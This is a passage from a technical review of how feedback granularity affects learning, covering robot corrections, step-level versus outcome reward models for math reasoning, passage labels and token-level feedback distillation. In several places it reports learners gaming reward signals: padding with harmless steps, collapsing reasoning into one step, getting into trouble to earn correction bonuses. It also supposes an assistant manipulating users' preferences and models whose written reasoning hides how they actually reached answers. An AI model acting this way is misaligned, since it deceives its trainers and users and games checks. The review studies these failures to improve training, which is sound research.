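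These results depend heavily on how the program made its mistakes. It added noise to the rewards behind each comparison, so its mistakes were mostly on close calls, whereas people also misclick or misunderstand the question. For demonstrations, it added noise to the situations and actions after they were recorded. A person struggling to control a robot makes a different kind of error, because each bad action changes the situation they have to respond to next.

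### When the reward model is right and the agent is wrong

The researchers also measured how closely each reward model's predictions matched the true reward on segments not used to fit it. This agreement hardly predicted how well the agent performed. In the four-legged robot task, the reward models agreed closely with the true reward, but the agents performed poorly. In a simulated humanoid task, agreement was lower, particularly with demonstrations, yet the agents came close to expert performance.

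Both mismatches can easily occur with the delivery robot. Suppose a reward model scores every recorded run correctly but gives a very high value to spinning in place, which the robot never did in those runs. The model will agree almost perfectly with the trainer on similar runs, but a robot that maximises its predictions will spin. Now suppose the trainer cares only about reaching a door at the east end of the building, and the reward model gives a point for every metre travelled east. Its step-by-step rewards are very different from the trainer's, but the robot still reaches the door.

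Therefore, neither measure is enough to show that the feedback conveyed the trainer's intent. The robot that heads east would go the wrong way in a building with the door at the west end. A transfer test could reveal such failures, but this experiment trained and tested its agents in the same environments.

### Corrections during a robot's practice

A trainer can take over the controls of a physical robot. This intervention shows that the robot was making a mistake, or was about to, and demonstrates what to do instead. It usually covers a stretch of movement, so it contains many corrected actions in a row.

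Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined such corrections with pass/fail marks. Their robots learned tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and threading a belt over pulleys. For most tasks, a person first gave 20 to 30 demonstrations. An image classifier then marked each attempt as a pass or fail, while the person watched and took over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The robot learned from these marks by reinforcement learning. The corrections were stored with the demonstrations, and this combined set supplied half of the data for each update.

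Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. Afterwards, the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials of every individual task. Tests on two of the tasks show what each signal contributed:

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail marks alone | 0% | 0% |
| Pass/fail marks and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
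| Pass/fail marks, demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

The robot needed corrections on these tasks even with about ten times as many demonstrations, but corrections alone were not enough. The robots in the third row used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. They had the same number of practice attempts and roughly as many corrections as the robots in the last row, but they only copied the corrections. Across the ten tasks with this comparison, the copying robots had an average success rate of 54% and took 10.2 seconds per task, compared with 5.6 seconds for the robots in the last row. A robot that learns from results can discover that a person's correction was slow or clumsy and improve on it, which a robot that only copies cannot do.

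The robot did not need corrections to learn to flip an object in a pan, a movement too quick for a person to correct easily. With 200 demonstrations and pass/fail marks, it reached a 100% success rate, compared with 46% when it only copied the demonstrations.

Luo and colleagues also found that the robot improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. If the person always rescues a bad attempt, the robot learns to overestimate how good the situations that led to it are, because they all seem to end in success. Newer systems use much the same combination of signals. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts with 20 demonstrations for each of five robot tasks and continues with practice and live corrections.

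### What success labels can teach without corrections

Pass/fail marks alone did not work in the experiments above, partly because those robots started with no useful skills. A robot that already succeeds sometimes can learn much more from such marks. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. People then marked each new attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

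The trainer judges only whole attempts, and the system converts these marks into judgements of individual actions. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty if the attempt is going to fail. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and 10 steps later predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so its actions have an advantage of 10. If the prediction had fallen only to 95, the advantage would have been −5. The system labels actions as positive if their advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The robot learns from both kinds, and is instructed to produce positive actions when it performs the task.

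The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections. Their success rate rose above 90% after the first round, and by the end they folded about 50% more items per hour. They also practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The number of boxes per hour doubled, and the robot folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within the time limit. Amin and colleagues did not repeat the box task without corrections, so it is unknown how much the corrections contributed to this improvement.

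Another of their experiments comes closer to testing intent. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier robot often folded it incorrectly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without any corrections or new demonstrations. Success labels were therefore enough to convey a specific requirement to a robot that could already fold shirts, given enough attempts. The test used one shirt in one starting position, so it doesn't show whether the robot would apply the requirement to other clothes.

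Amin and colleagues think corrections are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find itself. They do not expect corrections to improve subtler qualities such as speed, partly because taking over disrupts the movement and even experts take over inconsistently. Their system still labels every corrected action as positive, whatever the second model predicts, which is reasonable only if people's corrections are good.

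### How people actually take over

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this assumption with eight people who supervised simulated robots on three tasks. To judge the corrections, the team trained a reference agent on each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action. The corrections were worse than both the reference agent's actions and human demonstrations. Some also followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A learner that treats every correction as the one right action may therefore be trained toward two good but conflicting solutions.

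Corrections may be even less reliable on robots with more complicated bodies. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, treats human interventions as a mixture of good and bad examples. It cites work in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot's hand jump.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose using corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to each action the person took, but the bonus must not raise the value of the situations that came before. Otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble so that it would be corrected and receive the bonus. When the researchers removed this safeguard, performance fell as the bonus grew.

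A two-armed robot succeeded more often at two real tasks with a method that combined imitation learning, reinforcement learning and a bonus than with another method that combined both kinds of learning but had no bonus. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials with the first method and in none with the second. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 trials with the first and 3 of 10 with the second, a difference of only four trials.

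Their results also make the case against copying corrections less clear. When four people supervised simulated robots, HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, learned part of the tasks, while the method from Luo and colleagues failed to learn within the practice allowed. Copying may therefore be better when practice is limited, even if learning from results eventually does better. The two studies also used different tasks, and in each the researchers' own method performed best.

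### Stepping in as a signal

A person who takes over also reveals something by their timing. The simplest interpretation is that the robot's last action was bad, and some simulated trainers work this way. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that it doesn't describe people well. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. What differed was recent progress, because people tended to step in when the robot had stalled or was losing ground. The researchers describe this with a simple rule:

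P(person takes over) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here V is the value of the situation, δ is the least progress the person expects over k steps, and α is larger than β. A person may lose patience with a robot that spends five seconds nudging a peg against the edge of a hole, even if no single nudge is a mistake. Because the problem is the whole five seconds, it would be wrong to blame the last nudge or to allow for a fixed reaction time, as COACH does.

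Stepping in when progress stalls also makes simulated trainers more realistic. The researchers ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with real people, then with different simulated trainers. The simulated trainer that followed this rule produced the same ranking as the people. Trainers that reacted to single bad actions or stepped in at random matched the human ranking less closely. The human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, but the result suggests that an unrealistic simulated trainer can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

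*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that most earlier methods learned from what the person did after taking over and ignored when or why the person took over. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* used both kinds of information, with 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. It turned each correction into a set of comparisons. For the period before the takeover, it assumed that each moment was better than the next, as if the person had watched the robot get steadily worse. For the period after it, it assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned.

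The researchers tried the second assumption at two granularities, comparing the two movements either as wholes or point by point at 30 matched points. They then measured the error in the learner's guess about the goal's location, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Comparing whole movements gave an error of 0.70 and comparing matched points gave 0.07, although the person had made the same correction in both cases. The comparisons from before the takeover gave an error of 0.16 without using the correction.

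Those earlier moments predicted better when the person would next step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the matched points. Combining both sources worked well for both purposes, but not significantly better than the best single source for either. The learner had to train on corrections whose true goal the researchers already knew, and the robot never acted on what it had learned. The results therefore show that timing contains information about a person's goal, but they do not yet show that a robot can use this information to reduce the corrections it needs.

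## Language-model experiments with labels on steps, passages and whole answers

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a trainer can label the result, each step, or any passage in between. Most experiments that compare these options use math problems, because a program can check the answer and people can check the reasoning.

### Training a model to judge solutions

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a right answer reached by a wrong step. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One of their models reasoned roughly as follows:

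1. Three outings with two masks each make 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer is right, but the reason for doubling is nonsense. An outcome reward model and a step-level reward model would learn different things from this solution. Both read a solution and predict after each step whether its label is "correct" or "incorrect", but the labels come from different places:

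| Type of reward model | Label for step 1 | Label for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct | Correct |
| Step-level | Correct | Incorrect |

For the outcome model, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives every step the same label. The model therefore learns to predict from a partial solution whether theeventual answer will be right. For the step-level model, a person finds the first serious mistake. All steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

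Either model can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. Picking the best requires a single score for each solution. An outcome model can use its prediction at the end of the solution, while a step-level model can multiply its predictions for the individual steps. If the step-level model gives Tyrion's two steps probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10, the solution scores 0.098, whereas a sound solution with two steps at 0.95 scores 0.90. Multiplying slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82.

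### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on a set of primary-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning.

One version of the model learned from final answers. It was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. Each version then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

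| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
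| Human solutions, then an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then a step-level reward model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating people, and required only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But much more of the reasoning behind those answers was bad.

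The best previous system had reasoning errors in 14.0% of its right answers, compared with 3.4% here. The system that reached 3.4% used an outcome reward model on top of human-written solutions, so step labels do not explain the improvement. The differences among the best systems are too small to interpret. Raters checked 200 solutions per system, and the 3.4% figure would be 0% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.8% if only one did.

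The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check reasoning without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

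### Eight hundred thousand step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder, competition-style problems and far more labels. OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral. For most solutions, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly chose solutions to label that reached a wrong answer but that their current step-level model rated highly, because the model must have rated at least one step wrongly in each.

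A fixed model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The step-level reward model's top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the step-level model as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-level model chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

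The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this was not a fair comparison of the labels. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, but people had labelled ones chosen to be especially informative. To make the comparison fairer, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-level model as a simulated trainer for much smaller models. It let them label the same solutions in three ways:

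- **Step labels:** the large model marks every step up to the first mistake.
- **Marks for sound reasoning:** the large model passes the whole solution only if it finds no mistake in any step.
- **Marks for the answer:** a program passes the whole solution if the final answer is right.

Small reward models trained on step labels were best at choosing among 500 solutions, whatever the amount of training data. When each solution got a single label, labels for sound reasoning worked noticeably better than labels for a correct answer. Judging the reasoning instead of the answer changes what the trainer looks for, while labelling the reasoning at each step instead of once per solution changes only the granularity. Both changes helped even though the test counted only correct answers.

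Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 results mainly to scale. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, about an eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, too, a small number of step-labelled solutions was about as useful as a large number of outcome-labelled ones.

Harder problems also make a failing mark less informative. If 95% of solutions to a problem fail, another failure provides only 0.07 bits of information, while finding the first mistake among ten steps can provide up to 3.3 bits. The two papers also tested different things. Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step labels produce a better judge of solutions but did not test whether those labels produce a better reasoner.

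OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) suggested that process supervision might offer two advantages at once, because it improved accuracy and rewarded reasoning that people endorse. It added that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Step labels made from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce step labels automatically. One method, used in Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a partial solution several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five continuations succeed, so the partial solution gets a label of 0.6.

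*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) explains that this label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. After Tyrion's "2 days in a day", nearly every continuation would end with 12 masks, so the nonsensical step would get a label close to 1. A sound step could get a label of 0 if the model cannot finish the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that faulty steps get labels that are too high when models correct their own mistakes.

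*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from continuations, on another language model's judgements, and on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. Human labels worked best for finding mistakes in solutions and labels from continuations worked worst, even though there were only 264,000 human-labelled examples, compared with 860,000 for each of the other methods. When the task was to choose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed and labels from continuations worked best, although human labels (64.9%) were only slightly behind model judgements (65.3%). The reversal makes sense because this task was scored by the final answer, so a reward model could do well by predicting success even if it missed bad reasoning.

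Another approach is to label each step with how much it changes the chance of success. If three in ten continuations started before a step succeed, and seven in ten started after it do, the step gets +0.4. This number is an advantage, as defined earlier. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) found that such labels made both reinforcement learning and the search for solutions more efficient, whereas previous automatic step rewards had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%. The continuations come from a separate model, which must not be too strong. If it succeeds every time, whether it starts before or after a step, the step gets zero, however useful it was.

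More recent methods need even less labelling. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model examines a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right, but gets a reward only for that prediction. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on 3,200 solutions was good at finding faulty steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no outcome labels either. People may no longer need to label every step to train a useful checker for mathematics.

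### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards

By early 2025, developers could train strong reasoning models without judging individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned mathematics, coding and logic from automatic checks. A program compared the model's mathematical answers with known ones and ran its code against tests. The program also checked the format of the reasoning and answer, but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, described earlier, using 16 answers to each question. The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

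DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning step-level reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found step-level models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and said its failure did not prove they could not work in training.

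For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models, whether trained on step labels or on outcomes, because it was concerned that they could be exploited. It was therefore choosing between a learned reward model and a program that could check the answer, as much as between fine and coarse feedback.

*Stop Summation* (2025) shows how a learner can exploit step scores. When the learner added up its scores, it wrote more and more steps of general thinking and fewer that solved the problem. For example, ten harmless remarks worth 0.5 each total 5 points, while two essential steps worth 0.9 each total only 1.8. This is the same problem as a robot walking in circles to collect approval. The paper instead judges a solution by its worst step, which gives the remarks 0.5 and the essential steps 0.9.

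That did not prevent every failure. When the researchers calculated the baseline differently, the model learned to put everything into one enormous step, which left no separate steps to judge. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed after 365 updates.

One alternative is to check steps with a program instead of a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests whether each operation meets conditions derived from its declared input and output types. This check is harder to exploit than a learned score, but a step can have the right type and still not be what the trainer wanted.

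### Right answers from outcome-trained models

R1-Zero's scores counted right answers, so they did not show how often its reasoning was sound. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human experts checked solutions to olympiad-style problems from models trained on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was right in only 39.7%. Right answers therefore came from flawed reasoning much more often than in the 2022 experiments, which used easier problems.

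*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found flaws in 26% of the right answers from a smaller mathematics model, as judged by another language model. It then used a step-level reward model to discard the lower-scoring half of the right answers before training on the rest. This removed 66% of the flawed answers, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random, but the share of flawed answers fell only from 26% to about 18%.

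These figures do not show that outcome training made the reasoning worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) concludes that such training encourages better reasoning, as judged by another language model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious. It checks, among other things, whether a separate model can work out the answer from the written reasoning. Both conclusions can be true, because rewarding answers can improve reasoning on average and still leave many answers with poor or irrelevant explanations.

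Checking only the final answer is more likely to reward faulty reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. The model treated one pair as attracting when it repelled, but still chose the right option, so an answer check would have rewarded the response despite the error.

A trainer can judge reasoning without labelling each step. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a reward model scored whole solutions against a list of criteria written for each problem. The "miracle steps" in the title are jumps to a right answer that the preceding reasoning does not support, which may happen because the model has memorized the answer. Training with these scores consistently worked better than training on final answers alone. However, the scorer stays fixed while the model improves,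 so it may score a valid new method too low.

A proof may have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and Lu, 2025) trained a model to verify proofs and used its judgement as the reward for another model that wrote them. The writer was also rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs. DeepSeek had avoided learned judges for tasks with checkable answers, but returned to one ten months later when the task was to produce the reasoning itself.

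### Labels on passages

Essays and explanations rarely have a single checkable answer, so trainers usually compare whole texts. They can instead mark individual passages as good or bad. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested both the length of text judged and the kind of error marked.

Their cleanest test of granularity used an existing toxicity detector, which scored text from 0 to 1, to train a language model to write less toxic text. One version of the model got a single reward for the complete text, while the other got a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had lowered the toxicity score. If three sentences move the score from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. Splitting the total this way does not change which complete texts are best,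 as with the rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be safe.

The judge and the goal were therefore the same, and only the granularity differed. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four attempts at each prompt, fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Sentence rewards also led to more fluent text and faster learning. The texts were no longer than 48 tokens, so even modest credit-assignment problems can make a difference.

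In their second experiment, people reviewed answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with factual errors, and whole answers that left something out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category and added up the models' scores. As a baseline, the same group of people also compared whole answers. Either kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

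The model trained on marked passages made fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive statements. The model trained on comparisons made more irrelevant or repetitive statements than it had before this training. When people compared the two models' answers overall, they preferred the model trained on marked passages 30.5% of the time and the other model 24.5% of the time, with ties in 45%. This modest advantage could come from the shorter passages or from naming the type of error, since the experiment changed both.

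Separate categories also require the trainer to decide how much each kind of error matters. Giving more weight to relevance produced shorter answers that left out more information and contained more factual errors. Without the relevance score, the model copied long stretches of its source material, and its answers became about 76% longer. People who compare whole answers weigh these faults against each other implicitly, though not necessarily consistently.

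*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when label categories do not match what people care about. The study used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned directly from the average rating. Others first predicted attributes such as brightness, distortion or agreement with the prompt, then combined them into an overall score. AI models, not people, produced these "fine-grained" labels, which described the whole image in more detail rather than marking parts of it.

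The model trained on overall ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better. In a separate test, however, people showed no clear preference between the images it chose and those chosen by a model with twelve attributes. They preferred its images 25.6% of the time and the twelve-attribute model's 24.9% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

The researchers then replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule based on three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model with labels for exactly these attributes now did better than one trained on overall marks. Adding other attributes helped little, and using only the wrong attributes made the model much worse. Detailed labels are useful if the designer knows what the trainer's judgement depends on. They can also take longer to give. In the human tests, people took an average of 53 seconds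 to judge an image overall, but about 186 seconds in total to judge eight attributes.

Marking text can add little time because the trainer has to read it anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and said why. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

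In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons of whole answers, which means it would win about 73% of direct contests between the two. Training on just the original and the fully rewritten answer gave 1,612, which was not significantly lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using complaints to produce a better answer, rather than from training on each edit separately. The human test covered only 40 prompts, and the advantage over ordinary comparisons was barely significant.

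People rarely highlighted exactly the same passages in that study. They had not been asked to mark every fault, so they did not necessarily approve of the passages they left unmarked. Wu and colleagues also found that people often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. A passage label may therefore be a more reliable sign that the trainer objected to something than of exactly where the problem begins.

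### When the method is part of the intent

A trainer who wants only the right answer and can check it reliably may not need to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption without knowing how to design a better one. Labelling the steps would require that design expertise and might discourage a good method that the trainer does not recognise.

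Sometimes the steps are part of what the trainer wants. A pupil who asks for help with the problem about Tyrion's masks needs a valid explanation, and a reader may be unable to trust a factual answer without its sources. DeepSeek had a simpler case when R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the later R1 model, the company added a reward for using one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Checking only the answers could not have conveyed that preference, because answers reached in mixed languages were just as correct.

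The theorem by Jia and colleagues does not remove this limitation, because it assumes that the total score includes the reward for every step. A check of the final answer gives full marks to a solution with a nonsensical step if the answer is right. More of these checks can help a learner find right answers, but the learner cannot infer from them that the trainer objects to nonsensical steps.

Outside mathematics, a bad step may improve the result, so someone has to judge the step independently of the result to convey an objection to it. Uesato and colleagues consider an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and could raise its score by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A reviewer who judges each action separately would not reward the assistant for the later change in preferences, and could mark the manipulation as wrong if they recognised it.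 Labels made by counting successful continuations would treat the manipulation as progress if it raised satisfaction.

The trainer can apply that judgement to a whole solution, as with a rubric, but step labels also show the learner where the problem is. In both cases, the trainer judges what the model wrote. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so a model could learn to give the explanation its trainer wants while reaching the answer another way.

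## Language-model experiments with written feedback and token-level signals

A comment such as "this crashes when the list is empty" can show a language model what went wrong without anyone labelling its steps. A failed coding test usually provides similar feedback in an error message. GRPO and similar methods discard this text and keep only the pass-or-fail result. Several methods from 2026 instead turn the text into a separate signal for every token, which is finer feedback than anyone could give by hand. But the model, not the trainer, computes these signals from its own interpretation of the text, and the evidence on how far to trust that interpretation is mixed.

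### From a comment to a signal for every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO, short for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. Distillation means training one model to match another's predictions. In SDPO, the same model plays both parts, but sees the feedback in only one of them:

1. The model answers a question.
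2. Feedback arrives, for example an error message from a failed test.
3. The model goes through its answer again with the feedback in view. It writes nothing new, but at each position it predicts which token should come next.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions, made without the feedback, towards these informed ones.

Training reduces the following loss:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<ₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, y<ₜ) )

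Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y<ₜ is the part of the answer before position t. KL measures how far the ordinary predictions are from the informed ones. The update treats the informed predictions as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n because Python ranges stop just before their second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model is given this comment, its predictions change mainly around the end of the range. Suppose the probability of a plus sign after "n" falls from 90% to 10%, and that of a closing bracket rises from 5% to 85%. SDPO divides each new probability by the old one and uses the natural logarithms of these ratios, −2.2 and +2.8, as the advantages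 of the two tokens. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

On 131 programming-contest problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. Half of each problem's tests supplied the feedback, and the full set determined the score. The model was trained and tested on the same problems, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) later ran both methods with the same model and problems in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* and found a smaller lead, with SDPO at 47.3% and GRPO at 45.6%.

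Hübotter and colleagues used held-out test questions in science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. These tasks provided only scores, not written feedback, so SDPO's feedback on a failed answer was a correct answer the model had written to the same question.

SDPO changes both what the feedback contains and how finely it applies. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token signals into a single number for each answer, which is as coarse as GRPO's feedback. This version still did significantly better than GRPO on the coding problems, so richer content helped even without finer granularity. Keeping the token signals separate improved results further.

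The error messages were only part of that content. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on how well the model can use what it reads. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Taking the feedback away

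A model that can revise its answer after a critique may not have learned to answer better the first time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer, receive a critique from a much larger model, and answer again. They then tested its first answers, without any critique.

| Training | Logic puzzle | Shortest path | MATH500 |
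|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 37.6% |
| Marks only, one attempt | 37.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Marks and critiques, two attempts | 35.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| The same, plus learning from revised answers | 80.2% | 83.0% | 54.8% |
| The same, plus predicting the critiques | 88.0% | 90.5% | 56.7% |

In the third row, ordinary reinforcement learning across both attempts taught the model to use critiques, but its first answers on these tasks were about as accurate as those of a model trained on marks alone. But on another puzzle, the same training raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% from marks alone.

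The method in the fourth row treats a revised answer as if the model had given it to the original question, without the critique, and rewards it for beating the average first attempt. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed and all eight revisions do. Each revision then has an advantage of 0.75 over the average first attempt, whereas comparing the revisions with their own average would give each an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing. The method in the last row trains the model to predict what the critique will say, which gives it practice in recognising its own faults.

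When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, learning from revised answers worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. The critic was a larger model rather than a human, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge of the tasks.

Like a retention test in human practice, this test removes the feedback and checks what remains, but a disappointing result has a different cause. Under the guidance hypothesis, people do poorly because they have come to depend on feedback. The model in the third row did about as well as one that had never seen a critique, so the critiques had not made it dependent. They arrived after the first answer, and nothing in the training taught the model to use their content in that answer. A model also can't forget overnight or drift during a test, as people can,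 because its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

### A likelier token is not always a better one

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, found that adding token-level signals can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME competition. Training on final answers alone gave 64.2% accuracy. Five variants that kept the reward for right answers but added token-level signals scored between 24.2% and 33.9%. These variants gave complete final answers more often than the model trained on final answers alone, so unfinished answers do not explain the difference.

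To produce the signals, another language model wrote two explanations for each answer, one helpful and one plausible but wrong. A token scored well if it was more likely given the helpful explanation than given the wrong one.

Such a score measures how the model's predictions change when it sees extra text, whereas an advantage measures how writing a token changes the chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equation 2z + 3 = 11 and the hint "Subtract 3, then divide by 2; z = 4." A correct solution might begin "Let's think step by step". Seeing the hint makes that opening less likely, and may do the same to correct steps worded differently from the hint. In their illustration, which uses a simpler score based on the hint alone, the correct solution gets a negative total.

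A model that has the answer also has less need to explore. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which teachers with access to solutions suppressed exploratory tokens at uncertain points. A model may need those tokens when it has to find the answer itself.

The two quantities do match in one case:

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ] = logit P(success | token) − logit P(success)

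The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that, among answers with the same opening, a particular token comes next in 60% of those that succeed and 20% of those that fail. Writing that token then triples the odds of success. But putting a helpful explanation in the model's input does not make the model predict tokens at the rates found in successful answers. The explanation may only raise the probability of tokens that match its wording, format or numbers.

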